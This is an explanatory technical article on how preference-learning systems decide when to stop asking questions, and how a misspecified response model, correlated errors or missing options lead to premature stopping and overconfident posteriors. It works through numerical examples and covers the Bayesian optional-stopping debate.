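# Stopping preference questions too early because the learner's model is wrong

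## How a preference learner decides that it has asked enough

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what a person wants by asking them questions. Decision analysts do it in interviews. Recommender systems, decision-support software and robots do it automatically, often by showing two options and asking which is better. Every question takes some of the person's time, so an automatic system needs a stopping rule, a condition under which it asks no more and acts on what it has learned. (Robots that judge whether they have watched enough demonstrations face the same problem.)

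Most stopping rules compare a cost or a tolerance with a quantity that the system computes from its statistical model of the person. If the model is wrong, that quantity can be wrong too, and the system may stop asking questions while it is still wrong about something important.

### The learner's model

A query is one question to the person, usually a choice between two options. The options are products in a recommender system and often trajectories (short recordings of ways the robot could move) in robot learning. The hypothesis space is the set of possible preferences that the learner can consider. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes each trajectory by a short list of measured features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the lane centre. A candidate preference is then a list of weights ω, one per feature, and the reward R(ξ) of a trajectory ξ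 is the weighted sum of its features.

The response model is the learner's assumption about how answers depend on preferences, including how often the person answers wrongly. The usual choice is the logistic rule, which robotics papers also call the Boltzmann rule:

P(person picks A | ω) = exp(β·R(A)) / (exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B)))

The rationality parameter β sets how noisy the person's answers are. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at high β the person almost always picks the better option. If A is better by one unit of reward, the person picks A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same rule with a temperature τ, which is 1/β. Doubling β has the same effect on the answers as doubling every weight, so a learner can estimate one only after fixing the scale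 of the other.

After each answer the learner updates its posterior, the probabilities it gives to the possible preferences, by Bayes' rule:

P(ω | all answers) ∝ P(latest answer | query, ω) × P(ω | earlier answers)

This product assumes that answers are independent given ω, meaning that a mistake on one query does not make a mistake on the next more likely.

### What another query is worth

Regret is the value that a person loses when the learner picks an option other than their best one. The learner does not know the true preferences, so it works with expected regret, the average of that loss over the posterior for the option that looks best now:

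ER = min over x of E{ max over y of R(y) − R(x) }

The value of information of a query is the fall in expected regret that the learner predicts from asking it. To compute it, the learner works out the posterior and expected regret for each possible answer, then weights the regrets by the probability it assigns to each answer. Vendrov and colleagues point out that the learner can use this value to decide when to stop asking, as well as which query to ask.

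Expected information gain measures something else, the fall in posterior uncertainty, with uncertainty expressed as entropy H in bits. An equivalent form is easier to read:

I(ω; answer | Q) = H(answer | Q) − E{ H(answer | Q, ω) }

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's preferences, which comes from noise in the person's answers. A query scores well when the learner cannot predict the answer but the person can give it easily. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a question that splits the range of speeds in half but that nobody can answer.

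Information gain and value of information can rank queries very differently. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that they coincide when the final task is to state probabilities under a logarithmic score, but they can differ when the task is to choose an option. Tuisov's counterexample has two unknowns, a fair coin whose outcome hardly matters and a biased coin whose outcome matters a great deal. Information gain favours asking about the fair coin, even though the value of that query can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the other's. A query with very little information does have little one-step value when the possible loss has a ceiling and depends only on the unknown that the learner is asking about, but the reverse does not hold.

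The query cost c(Q) covers the user's time and effort. It must be in units of regret if the learner subtracts it from regret, and in bits if the learner subtracts it from information gain, so someone has to decide, for example, how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth.

### Three stopping rules

Bıyık and colleagues have the robot stop when even the best available query costs more than it is expected to reveal:

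stop when max over Q of { I(ω; answer | Q) − c(Q) } < 0

Their Theorem 3 states that a robot that learns by information gain should stop if and only if the best single query has a negative balance, meaning that its expected information gain is less than its cost. Asking a query with a non-negative balance loses nothing in expectation. If even the best query has a negative balance, any batch of further queries also loses in expectation. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a batch yields at most the sum of what its queries would yield separately, and each of those yields is less than the query's cost.

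They tested the rule on simulated users in four tasks: an abstract linear system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a reaching task for a robot arm. The cost function contained a free constant, which they tuned on 100 simulated users. For each user, they found when the learned weights levelled off and recorded the constant that would have stopped the robot there. Weights counted as level once their agreement with the true weights had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three queries in a row. They then used the average constant on 100 new simulated users. In all four tasks, total information minus total cost was near-optimal when the robot stopped, and a flat cost per query gave similar results.

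The simulation results are good evidence that the stopping rule works when the learner's model is right, but little evidence of how it works otherwise. The learner's own model computes the score, the simulated answers come from the kind of choice rule that the learner assumes, and the tuning uses true weights, which nobody has for a real person. The paper's human participants, 15 with the simulated tasks and 12 with the physical robot, answered a set sequence of 30 queries, so the rule was never used to decide when to stop asking them. Bıyık and colleagues say that the accuracy of the human model limits the approach.

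A second kind of rule drops the prediction about the next query and looks at how much is still at stake:

stop when ER ≤ δ

An older stopping rule uses worst-case loss. *RIGA* (2023), which combines elicitation with a genetic algorithm, describes asking questions until minimax regret falls below a tolerance δ. Minimax regret is the largest loss that the safest recommendation could still cause under any preference compatible with the answers. If δ = 0 and the answers are true, the procedure ends at the person's best option. But a learner that takes every answer as true can permanently rule out the person's real preference after one wrong answer. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) replaces these worst-case losses with expected losses under a probability density over preferences.

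The remaining rule sets a limit on the chance of error:

stop when P(recommended option is not the best | answers) ≤ α

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, apply it to comparisons in which the person says how many times better one option is than another. They bound the error probability by a sum over the rivals j of the current leader ℓ:

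P(ℓ is not best | answers) ≤ Σ F( −(x̂ℓ − x̂j) / (s·√Rℓj) )

Here x̂ is an option's estimated priority on a log scale, F is a Student-t distribution function, Rℓj is larger when the comparisons so far link ℓ and j only indirectly, and s is the estimated size of the error in an answer. In their worked example with seven drinks, the bound is 0.353 after six comparisons, 0.143 after seven and 0.049 after eight. At α = 0.10, the system stops after the eighth of 21 possible comparisons and recommends water. If options were nearly tied, the system would keep asking questions for a long time about a choice that hardly matters, so Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also give a version of the rule that tolerates a small loss, for example 5%.

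In all three rules, the designer sets the cost or threshold, and the number compared with it comes from the learner's model. Information gain averages over the answers that the response model predicts. Expected regret averages over the preferences in the hypothesis space, and the error probability is the posterior weight on the leader's rivals. The bound for the drinks is a partial exception, because s grows when a person's answers contradict one another. But s also depends on a noise level that the designer sets beforehand. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek state explicitly that the bound holds under the working model and does not guarantee how often the system will err.

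### A calculation with a correct model

Suppose a learner must choose option A or option B for someone. It correctly assumes that the odds are even at the start, that the wrong choice loses 100 units, and that each answer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows what the learner computes as answers in favour of A come in.

| Answers so far | Probability that A is better | Expected regret | One-step value of the next query | Expected information gain |
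|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50 | 40 | 0.53 bits |
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 0.21 bits |
| A, A | 98.8% | 1.2 | 0 | 0.03 bits |

The first answer cuts expected regret from 50 to 10. A second answer, taken alone, has zero value. It agrees with the first with probability 0.82, which lowers expected regret to about 1.22, and disagrees with probability 0.18, which returns the odds to 50/50 and expected regret to 50. The average is 0.82 × 1.22 + 0.18 × 50 = 10, the same as before the second answer. A second answer can only confirm A or produce a tie, and in a tie A is still as good a choice as B, so no single further answer can improve the decision.

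A learner that looks one query ahead therefore stops after one answer, with a 10% chance of being wrong, however small the penalty for another query. It could instead ask a second time, and a third time only if the first two answers disagree. That plan takes 1.18 more queries on average and lowers expected regret to 2.8. It is worthwhile whenever the penalty per query is less than about 6 units.

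*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) studies this one-step policy for programs that decide how long to simulate before they act, a problem with the same mathematics. The paper calls the policy myopic and observes that it tends to stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one observation. It also proves that whenever the myopic policy continues, the optimal policy continues too, so with a correct model the myopic policy may stop too early but never too late. Designers accept this error because an exact analysis takes a lot of computation. It has to consider every possible sequence of observations, as *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) explains.

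Returns to information need not diminish steadily. In the example, three successive answers are worth 40, 0 and 7.2 units. Economists call this pattern the non-concavity of the value of information. Whitmeyer (2024) traces it to a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*.

Information gain avoids only part of the trap, even though it never reaches zero in the last column of the table. Suppose the learner subtracts 0.04 bits from the information gain of each query. After two answers for A, the next query yields 0.03 bits, so the learner stops under the rule of Bıyık and colleagues. It could instead ask a third query, and ask a fourth only if the third answer contradicts the first two. The third query loses 0.01 bits on average, but there is an 11% chance of a contradiction, which would return the learner to 90% confidence and make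 the fourth query yield 0.21 bits. Overall, this plan gains about 0.009 bits on average. The proof of Theorem 3 does not cover such plans because it fixes the number of further queries in advance. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) restate the theorem as a result about the best time to stop "in expectation". They also acknowledge that information gain is not adaptive submodular, which means that an answer can make a later query more informative.

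With the same numbers, a learner that stops once its expected regret is at most 5 units, or once its chance of error is at most 5%, continues after the first answer and stops after two answers that agree. Neither threshold rule depends on a forecast of the next answer's effect, so a one-step value of zero can't make the learner stop.

### Misspecification and premature stopping

None of this early stopping comes from a false belief about the person. The learner's model is misspecified when no value of ω makes its response model give the right probabilities for every answer. Misspecification takes two main forms.

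A wrong noise model can make the learner stop too early. The learner may set β too high and so treat careless answers as reliable. If the answers in the example were right only 60% of the time, the learner would still compute an expected regret of 10 after the first one, when the correct figure is 40. It may also wrongly assume that answers are independent. Someone who has misread the question will probably misread it again, so their second answer adds much less information than the learner assumes.

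The other way the model can be wrong is by leaving out the true hypothesis. The driving simulator of Bıyık and colleagues describes a trajectory by lane position, speed, heading and distance to the other car. No set of weights on those features can express the preference of a passenger who mainly minds hard braking. The learner will still attribute the passenger's choices to speed or distance, because its posterior must sum to one over the hypotheses it contains, which leaves no probability for a cause outside them.

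A learner stops too early if, under a correct model, another query would still be worth its cost, counting the later queries it makes possible. The number of queries alone doesn't show whether this has happened. If each query in the A/B example costs 10 units, the learner should stop after one answer, because even perfect knowledge would save only 10 more units. If each query costs 2 units, the learner should keep asking until one option leads by two answers. This takes 2.4 queries on average, but alternating answers can prolong it without limit, so no fixed number of queries is right for every person.

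The definition covers early stopping from any cause, and the one-step rule sometimes stops too early even with a correct model. Measuring how much early stopping is due to misspecification requires running the same rule twice, once with the learner's model and once with a correct one. At 2 units per query, a one-step learner stops after a single answer whether it wrongly assumes 99% accuracy or correctly assumes 90%, so the wrong assumption doesn't change when it stops in this case.

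## Theory: why a wrong model becomes certain too soon

Bayes' rule compares the learner's hypotheses only with one another. If ω₁ gives the latest answer a probability of 0.6 and ω₂ gives it 0.3, the odds of ω₁ against ω₂ double, even if the correct probability was 0.05. A narrow posterior can therefore mean that one hypothesis is right, or only that one is less wrong than the rest. A stopping rule that uses only the posterior gives the same result in both cases.

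### Where the posterior settles

After n answers, the learner's odds between two candidate preferences are roughly

log odds of ω₁ against ω₂ ≈ log prior odds + n·( D(ω₂) − D(ω₁) )

Here D(ω) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly ω predicts the person's answers:

D(ω) = E{ log( true probability of the answer / probability of the answer under ω ) }

The average is over the answers the person actually gives. D(ω) is zero if ω gives every answer its correct probability, and positive otherwise. Because n multiplies the difference, even a slightly better fit produces overwhelming odds after enough questions. The posterior therefore concentrates on the best-fitting parameter ω*, the candidate with the smallest D. This happens even if the model is misspecified, although ω* is only guaranteed to be the person's true preference if the model is correct.

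Suppose a passenger cares only about hard braking, but the learner's only feature is speed. Each query shows two trajectories that differ by one unit of speed. The slower one also brakes more gently in 80% of the queries, and the passenger picks the gentler one 90% of the time. The passenger therefore picks the slower trajectory in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the queries. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, the best-fitting weight on slowness is log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, although the passenger's real weight on speed is zero. The learner's 95% interval for the weight typically runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 after 100 answers, and from about 1.00 to 1.09 after 10,000. The car can then choose a slow route with sharp stops, even though the learner calculates almost no risk in that choice.

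The mathematics of this goes back to Robert Berk, who proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set of parameters he called the asymptotic carrier. This set can contain several points, and the posterior may keep moving among them. For example, if a person chooses between A and B by pure guesswork, "A is better" and "B is better" fit the answers equally well. The odds then wander without limit, and the learner spends long stretches nearly certain of A and others nearly certain of B. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even though the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the analysis to models with infinitely many parameters.

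These theorems need stronger conditions than their counterparts for correct models. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found regression problems in which the posterior puts most of its weight far from the best-fitting parameter. So the posterior usually converges to ω* in small, smooth models, but a learner with a very flexible hypothesis space may do worse.

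### How narrow the posterior becomes

The stopping rules depend on the width of the posterior as well as its centre. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out both for smooth models with a finite number of parameters. With many answers, the posterior is close to a normal distribution. Its centre is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that gives the observed answers the highest probability, and its covariance is

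J⁻¹ / n

If someone repeated the whole interview many times, the estimate would vary from one interview to the next with covariance

J⁻¹ K J⁻¹ / n

J is the average curvature of the model's log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter. It measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameter moves away from that value, and a sharp curve gives a narrow posterior. K is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope across answers. It measures how strongly individual answers pull the estimate in different directions. J and K are equal when the model is correct, so the second formula reduces to the first and the posterior has the right width, but they can differ when the model is misspecified. Statisticians call the second formula the sandwich covariance because K sits between two copies of J⁻¹.

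To restate the paper's example in terms of ratings, suppose a person rates the same option several times, and the learner assumes that the ratings vary around the person's true opinion with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the real figure is 2 points, then J = 1 and K = 4. After n ratings, the posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√n, but the estimate's actual standard deviation is 2/√n, so the learner's 95% interval contains the true opinion only 67% of the time. More ratings don't raise that percentage, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate. If the ratings vary less than the learner assumes, the interval is too wide. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the coverage of such an interval can come arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reaches the same two-sided conclusion for models with several layers,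 such as one that pools many users.

For a learner with one parameter, the formulas also show how early it stops. Suppose it stops when the standard deviation of its posterior falls to w. This happens after 1/(J·w²) answers, but the estimate's actual standard error falls to w only after K/(J²·w²) answers. The learner therefore stops after a fraction J/K of the answers it needs, which is a quarter in the ratings example.

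Correcting an interval's width does not correct its centre. In the braking example J and K happen to be equal, so the interval from 0.6 to 1.5 is a sound 95% interval for the best-fitting weight of 1.05. But it is useless as an interval for the passenger's real weight on speed, which is zero. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) treats the opposite case, where the best-fitting parameter is exactly the quantity the analyst wants but the coverage can still be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

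All of these results describe what happens after many answers, and the simplest version of the theorem requires independent observations. But preference learners stop after few answers and usually choose each query based on earlier ones. It is therefore useful to also consider a small example that we can calculate exactly.

### Answers less reliable than the learner assumes

The learner from the earlier example must again choose A or B, with 100 units at stake. It still assumes that each answer is right 90% of the time, and it stops asking questions when expected regret falls below 2. But the answers are now right only 60% of the time.

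Each answer for A multiplies the learner's odds on A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each answer for B divides them by 9. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of answers for one option minus the number for the other. At a lead of k, the odds are 9ᵏ to 1 and expected regret is 100/(1 + 9ᵏ). Expected regret first falls below 2 at a lead of two, so the learner stops there.

The lead is a random walk. It moves one step towards the better option with probability p and one step away with probability q = 1 − p, until it reaches k on one side or the other. Gamblers face the same problem when two players with equal stakes bet a pound at a time until one is ruined. *Section 3 Gambler’s ruin*, from a set of University of Leeds lecture notes, derives the solution by asking how the chances change after the first step. For a walk that starts midway between the two limits, its formulas simplify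 to

P(wrong choice) = rᵏ / (1 + rᵏ), where r = q/p

average number of queries = k·( 1 − 2·P(wrong choice) ) / (p − q)

The second formula also follows from Wald's lemma, a standard tool for finding the expected length of a sequential test (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Average sample number*). By the lemma, the average final lead equals the average step, p − q, times the average number of steps.

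With p = 0.6 and k = 2, r is 2/3, and the chance of a wrong choice is (4/9)/(13/9) = 4/13, or 30.8%. The average number of queries is 2 × (1 − 0.615)/0.2 = 3.8. Grouping the answers in pairs gives the same figures. Two answers that disagree cancel out, so questioning continues until a pair agrees. A pair agrees with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the learner needs 1/0.52 pairs on average, or 3.8 queries. Among the pairs that agree, 0.16/0.52 = 30.8% agree on the wrong option.

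A correct model would multiply the odds by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for each answer. Expected regret would first fall below 2 once the lead k is large enough that 1.5ᵏ exceeds 49, which happens at k = 10. The same formulas give an average of 48 queries before stopping.

| Assumed accuracy | Real accuracy | Lead at the stop | Average queries | Expected regret the learner computes | Real expected regret |
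|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 60% | 2 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 30.8 |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 48.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 90% | 10 | 12.5 | 1.7 | less than 0.001 |

The learner's confidence at the stop is always 98.8%, whoever answers. Less reliable answers make the session longer because more of them cancel out, but the average length grows only from 2.4 queries to 3.8, when it should grow to 48. Two successive answers disagree 48% of the time, while the learner's model predicts 18%. This gap would be a clear sign that the model is wrong, but the posterior doesn't reflect it, because ten answers that split six to four give the learner the same odds as two answers that agree.

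Even a moderate error in the assumed accuracy can push the real regret above the tolerance of 2. A lead of two keeps regret below 2 only if the answers are right more than 87.5% of the time. If they were right 85% of the time, the real regret would be 3.0. At 80% it would be 5.9, and at 70% it would be 15.5.

When answers are right 60% of the time, going from a lead of two to a lead of three takes 4.3 more queries on average and reduces regret by 7.9 units. Stopping at two is therefore premature if the penalty per query is less than about 1.8 units of regret. With a penalty of 2 units, a learner with the correct model would also stop at a lead of two, so the misspecified learner would stop at the right time even though it computes a regret of 1.2 when the actual regret is 30.8. With a penalty of 1 unit, the correct stopping point is a lead of four. Continuing to a lead of ten makes sense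 only if the penalty is less than about 0.15 units.

The last row of the table shows the reverse error. A learner that assumes 60% accuracy when the true accuracy is 90% waits for a lead of ten and asks 12.5 queries on average, when 2.4 would be enough. The ten extra queries reduce regret by about 1.2 units. They waste the person's time and, in a real product, might make the person give up, but the final choice is almost certainly right. Overstating reliability instead harms the final choice, and the person may not notice until much later.

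Stopping at a fixed lead works very well when the assumed accuracy is correct. It is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses after every observation and stops once the evidence for one is strong enough. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The proof takes the two hypotheses as given, and the test uses no observations to check whether either is right.

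### Mistakes that repeat

The learner can know exactly how often a person errs and still stop too early, if it wrongly treats the errors as independent. Suppose each of n answers varies by s², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(s²/n)·( 1 + (n − 1)·ρ )

Independent answers would give s²/m for an average of m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of answers:

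m = n / ( 1 + (n − 1)·ρ )

Ten answers with a correlation of 0.3 count as 10/3.7 = 2.7 independent ones. A hundred count as 3.3, and no number of answers can count as more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In the notation of the limit theorems, K is 3.7 times J after ten answers, so the posterior is about half as wide as it should be. The ratio of K to J grows with every answer, which makes this case worse than the ratings example, where it stayed at 4.

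The effective number is exact for averages but only a rough guide to the odds between two hypotheses, so the A/B case needs a separate calculation. Suppose 73% of people understand the query and never err, while the other 27% half-misunderstand it and are right 63% of the time. Overall accuracy is 90%, as the learner assumes, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.3. A learner that stops at a lead of two still computes an expected regret of 1.2. But it makes the wrong choice for 26% of the people who half-misunderstand, so the actual expected regret is 0.27 × 26, or about 6.9.

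The length of the session would not reveal the problem, because the learner asks 2.5 queries on average when errors are shared and 2.4 when they are independent. The first two answers agree 87% of the time, slightly more than the 82% the model predicts, because shared mistakes make people look more consistent than they are. Lower accuracy would instead produce more contradictions.

In the extreme case, one person in ten reads the labels the wrong way round and nobody makes any other errors. Accuracy is again 90%, but ρ is now 1. The learner stops after two answers with a real regret of 10, and asking the same query fifty more times wouldn't change it. Only a query that the misreading doesn't affect, such as one with pictures in place of labels, would help. Tempering, which makes every answer count for less, can correct the learner's confidence in such cases but can't supply the missing information.

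### When a wrong β does no harm

β and the scale of the weights have the same effect on the answers, so a learner that assumes β = 3 when the truth is β = 1 can still make exactly the right predictions by shrinking every weight to a third of its real size. A wrong β therefore changes only the scale of the learned weights and leaves the ranking of the options the same, provided that the weights can take any size.

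Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, and its Boltzmann model is the logistic rule with the long-run value of each action in place of the reward. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that a learner with this model recovers the correct ordering of policies (rules for choosing actions) even if its value of β is wrong, but has no such guarantee for any other error in the response model. A learner that only needs to find the best policies, not the whole ordering, can tolerate much more error. It succeeds as long as the best action is always the one the person chooses most often and every action has some chance of being chosen. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

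The guarantee holds only if the learner's model can reproduce the behaviour it observes. Designers often normalise the weights, for example by making their squares sum to one. If they also fix β, the model allows for only one level of decisiveness. It then cannot reproduce the behaviour of a less decisive person, and each of that person's answers moves the posterior too far.

The A/B example is extreme because the learner considers only two preferences, and the gap between the options is the same size in both. Answers are 90% accurate when β times the gap is log 9 ≈ 2.2, and 60% accurate when it is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If the learner could adjust the size of the gap, it would eventually settle on less than a fifth of the assumed value and correctly predict how often each answer occurs. With the gap fixed, it cannot account for a run of contradictory answers and keeps asking until one answer leads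 by two.

A prior that is too tight has almost the same effect. Suppose the learner leaves the accuracy open and gives equal prior weight to 60% and 90%. After two answers for A, its expected regret is

100 × (0.16 + 0.01) / (0.36 + 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 12.7

so it goes on, and if nobody contradicts A it stops after five answers. Now suppose it gives the lower accuracy a prior weight of only 1%. Its expected regret after two answers for A is 1.4, and it stops there, as it did when it ruled out the lower accuracy completely. A long series of answers would overcome the 1% prior, but a learner that stops after two answers never collects one. Skalse and Abate's theorem describes a learner with unlimited data, so it offers little comfort about a stop this early.

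Even with free weights, a wrong β can make a stopping rule that uses regret stop at the wrong time. If β is three times too high, the learner infers values that are a third of their real size, and its expected regret shrinks by the same factor. A tolerance of 2 units then allows a real regret of 6, even though the learner ranks every option correctly. Information gain doesn't have this problem once the data outweigh the prior, because it depends only on the probabilities of answers. Stating the tolerance as a share of the gap between the best and worst options also helps, because the expected regret and the gap shrink together. Simulations with deliberately wrong values of β can test how much this matters in practice.

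The harmlessness of a wrong β shouldn't be treated as typical, because other errors in the response model can do more damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the true and the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. They confirm that a wrong β adds no error. But if the learner is even slightly wrong about how strongly the person discounts the future, it can't guarantee any distance below 0.5, at which the two rewards have almost nothing in common. These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that a narrower set of candidates might exclude them. The discounting error also can't arise in queries about whole trajectories whose reward is a plain sum of features without discounting.

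### When the best option is missing

In the next example, the A/B learner correctly assumes that the person's answers are right 90% of the time, but there is also an option C that it does not know about. C is worth 50 units more to the person than the better of A and B. The learner asks only about A and B, and the person leans towards A.

| Lead of A over B | Expected regret the learner computes | Real expected regret |
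|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 50.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 50.0 |

The value of information can't exceed expected regret, so the value the learner assigns to any further query falls to zero as the middle column does. The right-hand column never falls below 50, however many queries the learner asks. Comparisons between A and B can't reveal the model's fault either, because the hypothesis "A is better, with 90% accuracy" gives every answer its correct probability.

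A missing feature still leaves a pattern in the person's answers. In the braking example, the passenger picks the slower trajectory in 90% of the queries where it brakes more gently and in only 10% of those where it doesn't. The learner records only speed, so it can't connect this pattern to braking and treats the exceptions as noise. A learner can also be wrong about which alternatives the person had when choosing. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman, Shah and Dragan found cases in which a wrong assumption about those alternatives is catastrophic for the inferred reward.

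Economists have studied the same problem in agents who learn from the results of their own actions. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, show that an agent with a misspecified model can keep its wrong beliefs even if it never stops experimenting. In one example, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones. A student's successive performances are independent, so a worse one usually follows a very good one, and a better one usually follows a very bad one. The instructor's model omits this regression to the mean, so the instructor attributes every change to the praise or the criticism. If the instructor praises every above-average performance and criticises every below-average one, the model fits best when praise lowers performance by 0.8 standard deviations and criticism raises it by 0.8. Both real effects are zero, yet the instructor becomes more certain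 of the wrong estimates with each new student.

Stopping too early and learning the wrong thing are therefore different failures, and more questions of the same kind would fix only the first. When answers are right 60% of the time, "A is better" remains the best-fitting hypothesis whenever A really is better. A learner that assumes 90% has the right answer in its hypothesis space but stops before it has enough evidence to find it. Waiting for a lead of ten would cut its real regret from 30.8 to 1.7. When C is missing or braking is unrecorded, more answers of the same kind only make the learner surer of the wrong conclusion.

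A learner can fail in both ways at once, depending on which queries it can ask. If it can only compare A with B, stopping is not premature even when C exists, because another such comparison would be worth almost nothing under a correct model too. But suppose the learner could ask whether the person would prefer something that isn't on the list, and that asking reduces the payoff by 2 units. Under a correct model that gives a 20% chance to an unlisted option worth 50 units more, a reliable answer is worth up to 10 units, so a learner with that model would ask. The learner that knows only A and B computes a value of zero for that query and stops.

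## Theory: whether the stopping rule and the choice of questions make things worse

So far the problem has been the learner's model. But the learner also checks its posterior after every answer and stops as soon as the result looks good enough, and many statisticians would object to this even if the model were correct. A researcher who runs a significance test after every observation and stops at the first positive result will report far too many false findings. The Bayesian reply to this objection is the strongest defence of using the model to decide when to stop.

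### Why the stopping rule drops out of the posterior

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, set the argument out in a few lines. Suppose a session ends after n answers because the learner's rule told it to stop there. Bayes' rule should use everything the learner has observed, including the fact that the session ended, so the odds between two hypotheses gain an extra factor:

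P(stop at n | answers, ω₁) / P(stop at n | answers, ω₂)

The stopping rule depends only on the answers, so given those answers, the learner is certain to stop whichever hypothesis is true. Stopping therefore contributes a factor of 1/1, which leaves the odds unchanged. After two answers for A, the odds are the same whether the learner planned exactly two queries or stopped because the first two agreed. The same reasoning applies to the choice of queries, as long as the learner bases each choice only on earlier answers.

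This rests on the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on a hypothesis only through the probability of the data under that hypothesis. Barnard applied the principle to stopping rules in the late 1940s. In 1963 Edwards and colleagues concluded that, in practice, a Bayesian may "collect data until a point has been proven or disproven".

The argument holds only if the stop carries no information of its own about the person's preferences, as when they leave because their bus has arrived. If they close the window because the recommendations already look right, that reveals something about their preferences, and a learner that ignores it loses information.

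### What the defence does and does not guarantee

The cancellation shows that the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, but it does not show that the posterior is correct. Hendriksen and colleagues separate three claims that people make when they call Bayesian methods valid under optional stopping. The cancellation proves one of them, stopping-rule independence.

Calibration means that, among many sessions that start from even odds and end at odds of c to 1, the favoured hypothesis should be true c times as often as its rival. This holds under any stopping rule, because every sequence of answers that ends at those odds is c times as probable under the favoured hypothesis as under its rival, and adding the probabilities of these sequences keeps the ratio at c.

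Frequentist error control limits how often the data give strong evidence against a true null hypothesis. The chance that the evidence against it ever reaches 1/α to 1 is at most α, even if the analyst looks after every observation. This guarantee holds even if the alternative is badly wrong, as long as the null describes the data correctly. But when the two hypotheses are that a person prefers A and that they prefer B, both use the same response model, so both are false if the model assumes the wrong accuracy for the person's answers.

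Stopping-rule independence survives a false response model, because it follows from the model's algebra whether or not the model is true. The other two guarantees fail, because their proofs treat the learner's answer probabilities as the real ones. The earlier learner assumes 90% accuracy when the real figure is 60%, and stops when one option leads by two. It ends every session with calculated odds of 81 to 1 for the leading option, but the real odds are 9 to 4. Error control also fails. If B is better and the learner keeps asking until A leads by two, its model predicts that A will reach that lead in 1 session out of 81. At 60% accuracy, A reaches it in (0.4/0.6)², or 44%, of sessions.

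We can test whether the stopping rule adds to the damage by comparing this learner with one that has the same wrong model but always asks four queries, about as many as this learner asks on average.

| Rule | Wrong choices | Expected regret the learner computes, on average | Real expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a lead of two (3.8 queries on average) | 31% | 1.2 | 31 |
| Always ask four queries | 35% | 18 | 35 |

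The stopping rule makes decisions slightly better but makes the learner's confidence much less accurate. About a third of the four-query sessions end in a tie, and the learner then correctly gives the two options equal odds of being better. A lead of two is equally misleading under both rules, with a 31% chance of error, but the stopping rule ends every session at a lead of two, so a designer who reads the logs sees only confident sessions.

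### Priors that nobody believes

Even with a correct response model, the defence depends on the prior. Calibration holds on average over preferences drawn from the prior, so it means little if real people's preferences are distributed differently. Designers usually choose priors for convenience, and *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) uses simulations to test how much of the defence still holds when they do.

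De Heide and Grünwald begin with an experiment by Jeffrey Rouder, who had defended optional stopping. A computer draws a true effect from the prior, generates data from it, and collects observations until the odds reach 10 to 1 or the sample reaches 25. Over 40,000 repetitions, the stated odds match the real ones. De Heide and Grünwald then give an example about wheat. The old fertiliser gives an average length of 1 metre, and the prior on the new fertiliser's effect is a Cauchy distribution, a common default with very heavy tails. This time they fix the true average at 1.3 metres instead of drawing it from the prior. The stated odds are somewhat wrong with ten observations and much more wrong with optional stopping. In sessions that stop early, they are well above the real odds.

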